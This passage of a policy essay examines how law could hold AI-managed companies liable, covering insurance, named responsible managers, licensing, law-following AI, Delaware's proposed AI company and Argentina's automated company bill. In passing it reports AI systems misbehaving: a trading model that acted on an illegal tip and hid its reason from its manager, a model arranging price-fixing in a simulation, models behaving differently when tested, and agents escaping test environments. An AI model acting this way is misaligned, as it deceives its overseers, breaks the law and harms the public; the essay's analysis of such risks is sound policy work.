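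The charge wouldn't make our plant buy the valve either, since the firm pays $1 million whichever valve it has. The charge is useful for what regulators do with the information and for the money it raises.

Simkovic bases his case for acting partly on an estimate that American businesses imposed about $4.3 trillion of costs on others in 2017 dollars, more than a fifth of national output. He reached it by adjusting for inflation a 1994 figure of $2.618 trillion from *Tyranny of the Bottom Line*, a 1996 book in which the accountant Ralph Estes added up estimates from many separate studies. The estimate covers all businesses, including those whose owners have no limited liability. The largest item in Estes's total, $1.2 trillion, is for price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising, which Simkovic says may stretch the idea of harm to outsiders. Without that item, Simkovic's estimate would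 be about 12 percent of output.

A smaller estimate from 1999, which Simkovic puts at $897 billion in 2017 money, includes the same $274.7 billion for deaths from workplace cancer, so it isn't a fully independent check on the larger one. Neither figure isolates the cost of limited liability, but Simkovic uses the lower one, 4 to 5 percent of output, to suggest a starting charge of 4 to 5 percent of revenue. Since the total revenue of all businesses is much larger than national output, even this charge would raise more than the harm he is trying to price. Estes instead proposed that companies publish detailed reports for workers, customers and neighbours, as they already did for investors, according to Multinational Monitor's *Book Notes* (1996).

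### Which tools work without an owner?

Double liability and unlimited shareholder liability work only if there are shareholders to collect from. In an ownerless firm built from two companies that own each other, an unpaid claim against one would pass to the other, which has only its own assets and is run by the same software. Wider liability would still be useful against Bayern's other design, the company with 1,000 powerless members. If the members split the $80 million that our plant couldn't pay equally, each would owe $80,000. Few people with savings would agree to join on those terms, so the founder would have to recruit people with no assets to lose.

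A capital requirement can apply to an ownerless firm, because the founder can supply the money at the start and no shareholder can take it out later. But nobody has to replace the money after a bad year. The requirement also deters the firm only if the AI values the money, and an AI may not care about losing a locked deposit it can't spend. A bond, too, deters the firm only if the AI values the money. A surety that usually asks a small company's owner for a personal guarantee would also have to rely on the collateral alone.

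Insurance depends least on an owner, and it requires less foresight from the AI than a lawsuit that may be years away. The difference between a $4 million and a $1 million premium appears in this year's budget, so it can influence any AI that is trying to balance the books now. An AI as careless with money as the early shopkeepers might ignore the difference, but it would soon be unable to afford cover.

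An insurer can also do some of what an attentive owner does. It can inspect the firm, insist on changes and withdraw if the firm refuses. If the law requires cover, withdrawal should close the business. But the insurer's interest is limited to the claims it might have to pay, and someone has to enforce the closure. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI-run companies by offering lax rules, and a firm with no human managers can easily register wherever the rules are weakest. The insurance requirement would therefore have to apply where the firm does business, as compulsory car insurance applies to drivers from other countries. Banks and landlords would also have to refuse firms that couldn't show a valid policy.

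## Can a responsible human, licensing or law-abiding AI fill the gap?

Insurance, bonds and capital requirements work through money, so they do little about harm that nobody traces to the firm. Lawmakers can also threaten the career of a person responsible for the firm, make the firm get permission before it starts operating, or require it to use an AI that refuses to break the law.

### A named person who answers for the firm

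*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains why legal responsibility still depends on humans. An AI has no body to lock up and no feelings that punishment could affect, and even a corporation's responsibility leads back to people. The simplest remedy is therefore to name a person who must answer for what the firm does.

Britain has tried holding individual managers responsible for what happens at its banks. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. A bank must assign each important area, such as risk or finance, to a named senior manager and describe her duties in a written statement. A regulator must approve her before she starts. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or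 ban her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

Unlike most shareholders, a manager whose name is on the statement has a reason to find out what is going on and the authority to stop it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which enforce these rules, have punished very few people under them. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to identify a whistleblower. That was the only enforcement action in the first seven years, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 68 investigations since 2017 but only two people who had received final notices. The rules had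 applied to about 49,000 firms since the end of 2019, according to FCA figures.

Most FCA investigations of senior managers end without a penalty. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) learned from a freedom-of-information request that the FCA acted in two cases between 2022 and October 2024 and closed 28 without action. The FCA opened 12 cases in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

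The rules may have made managers behave better despite the small number of fines, and a long investigation can damage a career even if it ends without a penalty. FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* (2025). The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for day-to-day supervision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). Under the regime, a supervisor who is worried about a bank's lending knows which manager to contact.

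The evidence that behaviour improved is thin. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that only 120 firms took part, less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and a survey of opinions can't separate the regime's effect from other changes after the crisis. According to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, the evaluation also found some unwelcome effects, including less diverse recruitment.

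The UK government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes letting firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. It would also remove the annual certificates and the statements of responsibilities from statute and let regulators decide what to require. A bill to make these changes reached the House of Lords in May 2026. Most respondents to the government's consultation supported the changes, but a minority warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from, for example, their group's headquarters. That risk would be greater in a firm where the AI or a distant owner chose the responsible human.

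AI is already making the regime harder to apply. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. According to the review, the regime has discouraged firms from treating penalties as just another cost of growth, but a manager may struggle to show that she took reasonable steps when an AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it. She is still clearly accountable, but has less control. If an AI made 10,000 decisions a day, she would have less than three seconds to review each one in an eight-hour day. She could set limits and test the system, but she couldn't supervise it as she would an employee.

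### Paid figureheads

The owner of an AI-managed firm could be the responsible human, but that would expose her to penalties beyond her investment, so she might prefer to pay someone else. Suppose the firm offers $60,000 a year for a few hours' work to a retired accountant, who would face a 2 percent chance each year of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000 a year, so the accountant may well accept. The firm pays the same salary whether or not it skips a safety test, so the salary gives it no reason to run the test. Raising the fine to $2 million would make such people more expensive to hire, but the accountant still wouldn't know about the test or be able to order it.

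Some countries' company laws already allow something close to this. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* examines one type of company in each of eight jurisdictions outside the United States. Five require a company controlled by other companies to name a human to act for it. In India, for example, two people must take responsibility for the partnership's official filings and are liable for penalties if it breaks the partnership law, but the law doesn't give them control of the business. LoPucki concludes that in most of these places software could hire such people, give them instructions and replace them if they disobeyed. Britain requires at least one human director, but he suggests that two corporate directors could outvote that person.

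Even a figurehead is a risk for anyone with something to hide because, as LoPucki points out, a nominee shareholder might ignore the software's instructions or reveal who is really in charge. Lawmakers could make such defiance or disclosure more likely by giving the responsible human access to the firm's records and the power to stop the AI, and by requiring a regulator's consent before the firm dismisses her. They could also limit how many firms one person may represent. These protections are most important in an ownerless firm, where the AI would otherwise choose and pay the person who is supposed to restrain it.

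### A parent company under human control

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a two-tier structure. An AI runs an operating company, which signs contracts and owns assets. A holding company, controlled by a person with fiduciary duties, owns the operating company, serves as its director, and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. This is an AI-managed firm, although Brensing describes it as a limited form of legal personhood for AI.

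An ordinary parent company can already overrule or close its subsidiary. Brensing adds several commitments that most parents don't make:

- The operating company's articles restrict its purpose and ban activities such as weapons development.
- It publishes reports every quarter and has an outside audit every year.
- It keeps secure records of the AI's important decisions, including the information and reasoning behind them.
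- A crime or a serious security breach leads to immediate suspension, and repeated complaints or persistent losses lead to a review.

Half of the net profit would stay in the operating company, and the other half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition of AI. A human owner who can't take the profits has less reason to tolerate a harmful strategy, although the advocacy would still gain from any extra profit. Brensing works on one such advocacy campaign, the AGI Rights Project.

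The fixed conditions for suspension are the most useful addition. An owner who promises in advance to suspend the AI after a crime may find it harder to ignore the crime when suspension is expensive. But the holding company would have a large say in whether a condition had been met, so the promise would be stronger if an auditor or regulator could suspend the AI without the holding company's agreement.

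*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the obvious objection to legal personhood for AI, that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". Brensing answers that the holding company would bear ultimate liability. But to reach the people behind that company, he relies on veil piercing, which victims can already attempt against ordinary parent companies. If our chemical plant is the operating company and has $20 million, and its parent has another $1 million, holding the parent liable for all of a $100 million accident would add only $1 million to what the victims collect. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus that could show whether the safeguards work in practice.

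### Permission, records and closure

A government could also approve the AI before it takes control of a firm, as British regulators approve senior managers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who wants to use an AI agent in high-stakes work to first demonstrate that it obeys the law. They mainly have government work in mind, but the same test could apply to an AI running a firm that handles dangerous chemicals.

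Testing can't rule out rare failures. If an AI breaks no law in 3,000 independent trials, a regulator can be 95 percent confident only that it breaks the law in fewer than about one case in 1,000. A firm that makes 10,000 comparable decisions a day could still break the law up to ten times a day. The trials also have to resemble real business, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. An update can change the AI after approval, so the regulator would need to know which updates require a new test.

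A licence can deter misconduct even if the licensing test is imperfect, because the firm can lose the licence. In the earlier heater example, the AI skipped a $40,000 test because it faced only a 10 percent chance of losing a firm it could replace for $200,000, an expected loss of $20,000. If a new licence added $300,000 in fees and delay, replacing the firm would cost $500,000. The expected loss would rise to $50,000, and the AI would run the test. This works only if the regulator recognises the new firm as a continuation of the old one or imposes the same fees and delay on every newcomer.

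A public register like the one Arbel and colleagues propose would help the regulator make that connection. A licence could also record which model the firm uses, so that a ban on one company would also cover the same system at another.

Activity logs address harm that would otherwise go undetected. DuPont's pollution was profitable as long as the chance of being caught was below about 19 percent, so records that raised the chance from 10 to 20 percent could have changed the decision. Someone outside the firm should also keep the logs, since the firm could delete its own copies. Records of payments, orders and sensor readings would be more reliable than the AI's own explanations. The GPT-4 trader that acted on an illegal tip hid its reason from its manager, so a log of its explanations would have contained the same false account.

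Suspending the AI stops further harm faster than a lawsuit can, but it doesn't compensate anyone. It may also hurt people who depend on the firm, such as patients whose clinic closes overnight. A regulator might therefore need to appoint someone to run the business during the suspension. Dissolving the company is a weak penalty on its own if the owner can form another within an hour.

### AI that refuses to break the law

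All of these measures would be easier to enforce if the AI were not inclined to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of loyal AI agent. A law-following AI helps the person it works for only within the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so helps that person and it expects to get away with it. It often obeys the law, since it avoids crimes that are easy to detect or not worth the risk. Fines and damages can restrain it only by making more crimes unprofitable.

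Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is now unnecessary, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. The agent they propose would look up the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would impose duties directly on the agent without giving it any rights, and would require people to design the agent to refuse illegal instructions.

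A law-following AI could restrain a firm where fines fail to deter it. A henchman in charge of the heater company skips a legally required test if the chance of having to pay is only 2 percent, if the firm is nearly bankrupt, or if it can cheaply start again. A law-following AI runs the test in all three cases because it doesn't weigh the penalty against the gain. It can also work in an ownerless firm, which has no human to refuse an illegal plan.

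A law-following AI still needs a law to follow. Suppose our chemical plant is strictly liable for accidents but no rule says which valve it must use. The AI could legally keep the old valve, since the firm's only duty is to pay for any harm afterwards, and an accident would still leave $80 million of claims unpaid. Under a negligence rule, a court would probably consider the old valve careless, because a new one would prevent harm worth more than its price. The AI would then have a duty to replace it, however little the firm owned. So the strict liability that Armour and Eidenmüller recommend works better with law-following AI if lawmakers also set safety standards.

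Many laws use vague terms such as "reasonable care" and "unfair competition", so an AI that refused everything legally doubtful might be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting it take some legal risk. But if an AI is allowed to take actions with a 5 percent chance of being illegal, and takes 200 such actions a year, it will break the law about ten times. It may also interpret unclear rules in its owner's favour, as company lawyers often do.

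Some harmful conduct is legal. No federal limit on PFOA in drinking water existed in 1984, so an AI that followed only specific regulations might have let DuPont keep contaminating its neighbours' wells. One that also obeyed general tort law might have refused, though lawyers could have argued about whether that law forbade it. Federal law did require companies to report evidence of substantial risks from chemicals, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty over claims that it had withheld such evidence. A law-following AI might have done the most good by sending its findings to the regulator.

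Somebody also has to check that the AI obeys the law. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI agents won't do so by default, and that there may be a market for AI henchmen that break the law for their owners. An owner could choose a less scrupulous model or retrain one whose weights are public. Knowing the law doesn't guarantee obedience either. Claude Opus 4.6 arranged price-fixing in a simulated market, which would be a crime in a real one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest penalties for people who develop or use henchmen, and technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems. They leave open which laws the agents should follow, and whether the requirement to follow them should apply outside government and other high-stakes work.

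### Choosing a jurisdiction and hiding the controller

A firm may be able to avoid all of these rules by registering somewhere else. The place of registration usually determines who may form a company, whether a human must help run it, and what it must disclose. LoPucki explains that a company can change its registration without moving its property. It can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge into one or, in many places, convert into one. If one state banned AI management, a firm could become a Cayman Islands company and keep the same warehouse and customers.

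Governments usually let a company register in one place and do business in another. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to let a British company do all its business there, even though its founders had avoided Denmark's stricter minimum-capital rule by registering in Britain. American courts generally hold that only the state where a company is registered can dissolve it, so California could shut a Delaware company's warehouse but couldn't dissolve the company. LoPucki also argues that states compete for registrations, which gives them a reason to require as little of companies as possible. He concludes that regulating AI control of companies is virtually impossible for any government.

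That conclusion is too strong for businesses that need a local presence. LoPucki himself accepts that a government can seize property within its borders and make compliance a condition of doing business there. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, for example, expects cryptoasset firms to base certain senior managers in Britain, wherever their customers are. A licence for an activity is therefore harder to escape than a rule about company formation, at least for a chemical plant or a taxi service. But a firm that sells software, takes payment in cryptocurrency and rents its servers abroad has much less for a government to seize.

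Enforcement also depends on knowing who controls the firm. Most American states allowed anonymous companies when LoPucki wrote. He expected control to be harder to hide in listed companies, where anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares must disclose their stake. A company that reported a large holding without naming any human behind it would attract suspicion, and an AI that hid behind nominees would be committing securities fraud.

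Brensing counts the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law on ownership reporting, among the reforms that partly answer LoPucki. But the Treasury has since exempted American companies. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state must report, and even they don't have to name American owners. Someone who wants to stay hidden may therefore do better with a company formed in Delaware than with a foreign one registered there. Banks may still ask who controls a company before they open an account, but that information doesn't automatically reach victims or the regulator of a chemical plant.

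### Comparing the tools

The table compares these tools with the financial ones, assuming the government enforces each rule competently. "Relocation" means registering the firm under another country's or state's law.

| Tool | Harm beyond the firm's assets | Undetected harm | Cheap restarting | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Helps up to the required amount | No help | Each new firm needs fresh capital | Helps only if foreign firms must comply |
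| Bond | Pays up to the value of the bond | No help | Each new firm needs a bond | Helps if required for local business |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays up to the policy limit | Little help, unless inspections reveal it | Helps if insurers recognise the owner or model | Helps if required for local business |
| Unlimited owner liability | Helps if the owner is wealthy | No help | Old debts follow the owner | Depends on finding and suing the owner |
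| Named responsible human | May deter, but pays victims little | Helps if she has access and looks | Helps if a ban follows her to other firms | Helps if she must live where the firm trades |
| Human-controlled parent | Pays little unless the parent has money | Helps if audits are independent | No help, since the parent can start another firm | Little help, since the parent can move too |
| Prior approval | Can keep dangerous firms from opening | Tests may reveal some of it | Makes each new start slower and costlier | Helps if required for local business |
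| Independent activity logs | Help establish fault, but pay nothing | Help most here | Can link a new firm to an old one | Help only if foreign firms must keep them |
| Suspension or dissolution | Limits further harm, but pays nothing | No help until someone finds the harm | Weak unless it also covers the owner and model | A local ban works, but dissolution may not |
| Law-following AI | Prevents illegal harm, but pays nothing | Prevents illegal harm even if nobody is watching | Helps unless the new firm uses a different AI | Weak if the harm is legal elsewhere |

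## What do the Delaware and Argentine proposals require?

Both proposals would create firms that are managed by AI and whose owners take the profit. The Delaware draft requires capital, prior approval and record-keeping, while the Argentine bill relies mostly on the company's own assets.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's draft of June 2026 would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC has a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent runs the business without routine human supervision and must keep a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business until a new one is appointed, which must happen within 30 days.

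A member that wants to restrain the company can read all its records, change the AI's training and abilities, and dissolve the company at any time. The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care. But only the member can sue in the company's name, so if it neglected these duties, it would normally have to sue itself to enforce them.

The draft's general rules let a human own an AIC, but during the trial period only organisations formed in Delaware could be owners. Every owner would therefore be an entity such as a corporation or an LLC, whose own limited liability would usually protect the people behind it.

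One AIC can't own another, which rules out two AICs owning each other. But the draft doesn't require a human owner further up the chain of ownership. One of Bayern's ownerless LLCs could in principle own an AIC, though it would have to name a human contact and persuade a state committee to approve it.

### The five-part capital test

The member must give the company enough cash at the start to make it "adequately capitalized", and must add more when necessary. To pass the test, a company has to meet five conditions:

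- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its line of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including those that depend on uncertain events, by more than a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term securities.

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure and no method for choosing one, so the protection for victims could be substantial or trivial.

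Suppose she sets it at $5 million for our chemical plant, which has $20 million of assets and no debts. Whether the plant passes the fourth condition depends on how accountants treat a possible accident. With the old valve, there is a 4 percent chance of $100 million in harm. If they count the average loss of $4 million, the company needs a little over $9 million in assets and passes easily. If they count the full $100 million, it needs more than $105 million and can't open. Ordinary accounting often leaves an unlikely loss out of the total.

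The same uncertainty affects how much the member can take out. Either the AI or the member may decide to pay the member a distribution, as long as the company passes the test afterwards. If nobody counts the accident, our company could pay out almost $15 million and keep just over $5 million. The requirement to hold enough capital for its line of business might prevent this, but the draft doesn't specify how much is enough. A member that receives too much has to return the excess only if it knew the payment broke the rule.

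The draft permits insurance but doesn't require it. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, asks whether Delaware should also require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, and whether some businesses should need more capital than others.

### When the owner has to pay

The member has limited liability but can lose it in two main ways. One is by using the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft uses "willful" more broadly than usual, to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The other is by causing or allowing the company to do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

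A member that never checks on its company may escape the first exception, since it hasn't obviously "used" the company to break the law. Ignorance helps less under the second exception, because if a company registered to sell books starts making fireworks, a member that should have noticed has allowed it. But a company whose stated purpose is to make chemicals may still be acting within that purpose when its plant leaks.

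The draft also prevents victims from holding an owner liable by arguing that the company was only the owner's tool or acted as its agent. This protection applies if the company was adequately capitalised when the harmful act took place. If it wasn't, victims may make these arguments but still have to prove them.

The duty to add capital creates a much larger uncertainty. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and Section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Once our plant owes its victims $100 million, it needs more than $105 million to pass the test. Read literally, the draft then makes the member contribute a little over $85 million, so the victims could collect everything they are owed and the member's liability would be close to unlimited.

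But Section 81-303 protects the member from having to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member's lawyer would argue that the duty to add capital covers ordinary business needs and can't override this protection. The victims' lawyer would reply that the member owes the contribution under a separate rule, not "solely" because it is the member. A court might well side with the member, because the victims' reading would remove most of the limited liability that the draft was meant to provide. Still, the victims' argument is serious, and lawmakers could settle the question with one sentence.

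Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. The conflict between these sections is one possible reason for doubt.

An owner might also avoid claims by closing the company early. A dissolved AIC can give known claimants as little as 120 days to submit their claims. A single notice in a Delaware newspaper can bar most other claims after three years. Victims who sue in time can recover money the member received after the dissolution, but usually not money it took out earlier. A victim who sues in the third year may have trouble proving the case, because participants in the trial program must keep their records for only two years after leaving it.

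### What the AI knew and intended

When a claim depends on knowledge or intent, Section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft presumes that the AI and its company know any fact the AI holds or can derive from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

If an AI manager had DuPont's measurements of the local tap water and had learned toxicology from published papers, its company could hardly claim ignorance. The presumption might even cover most published science, since a large model can derive much from its training. Fasken notes uncertainty about how these presumptions would work in practice. For instance, the draft doesn't specify what evidence would rebut them or whether they would apply in a criminal trial under another statute.

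The presumptions apply to the AI and the company but not to the member that owns it. They could help victims win a lawsuit against a company with $20 million. But to collect the other $80 million by proving that the owner used the company to break the law, the victims would need evidence of what the owner itself knew or should have known.

### A trial for companies that deal with companies

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. The act would expire three years after it became law unless legislators extended it. An applicant would have to explain how it would stop its AI and swear that it has the technical ability to do so.

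A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The governor and the Secretary of State would choose six of the members, a majority, and the Secretary of State would chair the committee. She or her deputy would also administer the programme from day to day. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application. Nobody could appeal against its decision to admit or refuse a company, so neighbours of a dangerous plant couldn't appeal against the admission of the company that runs it. A company suspended by the administrator could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final.

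An applicant can ask for exemptions from state laws, regulations and licences, although the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it. Criminal law, consumer-protection law and liability for damages still apply. But if an agency waived a safety standard, an AI built to obey the law would no longer have to follow that standard.

Participants may test their products only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities that do business with the AIC. Individuals don't count as entities, so an AIC couldn't sell heaters to households. Before doing business with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that its owner has limited liability, that the state doesn't endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain.

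The family downstream gets none of these warnings. A chemical plant that sells only to other companies satisfies the rule about counterparties but can still poison a well. Applicants must describe the risks to the public, but the draft's approval standard requires only a plan to protect counterparties if the test fails. The family can sue the company and, if it learns of the danger in time, ask the state to intervene. The administrator can suspend or close an AIC immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think it is harming the state's residents. Closing the plant could stop a leak but wouldn't compensate the family for harm already done.

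The draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try. The committee could refuse such an applicant, but the draft does not require it to.

Public descriptions of the proposal include some safeguards that the June draft doesn't. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, told Delaware Public Media that a lawyer would review the AI's logs (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). Fasken describes built-in limits that the AI would check before acting. The June draft requires only the signed records, so a later draft or the committee's own rules would have to add the other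 safeguards.

### Would the AIC make a better defendant?

The sponsors mainly argue that victims need someone to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that a recognised legal form would give responsibility and damages "a defined target". John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that without a recognised legal form in the United States the activity will move offshore, where courts can't reach it. The trial would also let legislators see how such companies behave before writing permanent rules.

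How much this helps victims depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. If a business worth $1 billion uses an AI agent directly, victims already know whom to sue, and all the business's assets are available to pay claims. If it moves the agent into an AIC with $20 million, victims may lose access to the other $980 million. But the same business could already put the agent in an ordinary Delaware LLC, which has no minimum capital requirement. Victims would have a better chance of collecting something from an AIC than from a nearly empty LLC.

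The LLC would still be available, so the state has to give owners a reason to choose the stricter form. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the attraction would be the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. TechRadar quotes Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, as expecting "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, and Zeberkiewicz's explanation supports that worry. Lipton's doubt points in the opposite direction, but both views are plausible given the conflict over the duty to add capital.

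The argument about offshore companies is strongest for software businesses, which can move easily. But someone who wants to hide from the courts gains little from a trial programme that requires disclosure, cash reserves and inspections, so the programme will mostly attract businesses that a court could have reached anyway.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the new form "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objected that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. He hoped officials would keep hazardous businesses out but found nothing in the proposal to guarantee that they would.

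Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies because so many businesses register there. That is a reason for Delaware to study them, but it doesn't answer Hoffman's question about why they need a new kind of limited liability.

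After reports that AI agents had escaped from test environments, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, pointed out that those environments were technical sandboxes, which are computer systems that confine software. Delaware's sandbox would be a legal one, and he compared the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but a fire code specifies what builders must install, while the draft leaves most of the equivalent decisions, including the minimum capital, to officials.

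Those officials also have a financial interest in the result. Companies registered in Delaware contribute more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a successful new form as a huge benefit to the state's finances. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million, but a reputation as the home of AI-run companies might be worth much more.

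In late October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he also feared hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked the state to provide documents from January 2025 onward by November 9, including officials' conversations with AI chatbots. Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs, and Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

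Meyer answered that the letter had come five days before an election and that the state would wait for the politics to calm down. Griffith said that her subcommittee had worked separately from the Secretary of State and had taken care to protect Delawareans from harm. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, also criticizes the proposal, because he expects the liability protection to encourage companies to use riskier models. The Superfund evidence gives his view some support, since plants released more toxic waste after their parent companies became harder to sue.

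Delaware's draft bill is behind schedule. A 2025 resolution asked the state's AI Commission to prepare legislation by January 2026 (Delaware News, 2025). At the end of October 2026, the commission still had questions about the text and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature. By late November, the draft was awaiting the legislative session that begins in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

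### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's proposal is part of a bill that would replace its 1972 companies law. Article 14 would recognise the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, which pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Any type of company in the bill could qualify, so the automated company isn't a separate legal form like the AIC. La Gaceta's *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain* reports that such a company would need the word "automatizada" in its name, and that a single person could own a company of any type.

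Under the clause quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, the company is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI causes to others. The clause doesn't mention carelessness, so victims could argue that it creates strict liability. Even then, a company whose assets were worth less than the damages it owed couldn't pay them in full. The reported provisions include no special capital, bond or insurance requirements for automated companies.

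The bill would also let companies describe their purpose in general terms, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. An AIC's owner can lose protection by letting the company stray outside a fairly detailed purpose. A similar rule would have little effect on a company whose stated purpose was any lawful business.

President Milei's government presents the change mainly as a way to attract investment. An official quoted by elDiarioAR gave the example of an algorithm that writes news articles. A newspaper could hire the algorithm's company, which would pay for any harm out of its own assets. The company would have no staff, but its shareholders would still receive the fees, so it would be an AI-managed firm with passive owners.

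The government also argues for freedom of contract. Paula Taddei Farfán, an official who helped present the bill, told senators that the state would no longer presume to know better than private individuals how to organise their businesses (El Litoral, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). This principle is reasonable for relations among a company's owners, but much weaker for accident victims, who never agreed to the company's rules. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told the Senate that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The experiments with AI shopkeepers and traders give some reason for caution.

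The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a different objection in *Nexus* (2024), before the bill appeared. He warns that the law already treats corporations as persons, so an AI in charge of one could earn money, hire people and pay for political campaigns to give AI more rights. More capital or insurance wouldn't answer this objection, because a well-funded company would have more to spend on politics. An owner who can dissolve the company offers some protection, but only if they disagree with what the AI is doing.

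The bill's first version didn't require the human administrator that CNA reported. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the text sent to the Senate allowed AI agents to replace humans on company boards. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that her side would seek changes to require responsible humans. Such a rule would achieve little if a company could hire a figurehead with no power over the AI.

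The bill has moved slowly in the Senate. A committee hearing in June ended without a report, and Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the government's allies revived the debate on August 11. Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* doesn't list the bill among the votes at the Senate's last ordinary session of the year. The ordinary period ended on November 30, and the government decides what Congress may discuss in any special session after that.

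### Organisations without a legal shell

The Argentine bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly through programs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Their members usually vote with digital tokens. A DAO need not use AI, but it resembles an AI-run firm because software carries out its decisions. Several DAOs have operated without registering as any kind of company, and members of some have been sued in the United States.

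In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The regulator said the founders had transferred the platform from their company to a DAO to escape enforcement. A federal court in California let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the DAO's online help box and discussion forum. Nobody defended the DAO, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website. In a separate case over a $55 million theft from the same project, another judge allowed customers to argue that the token holders were partners and therefore personally liable.

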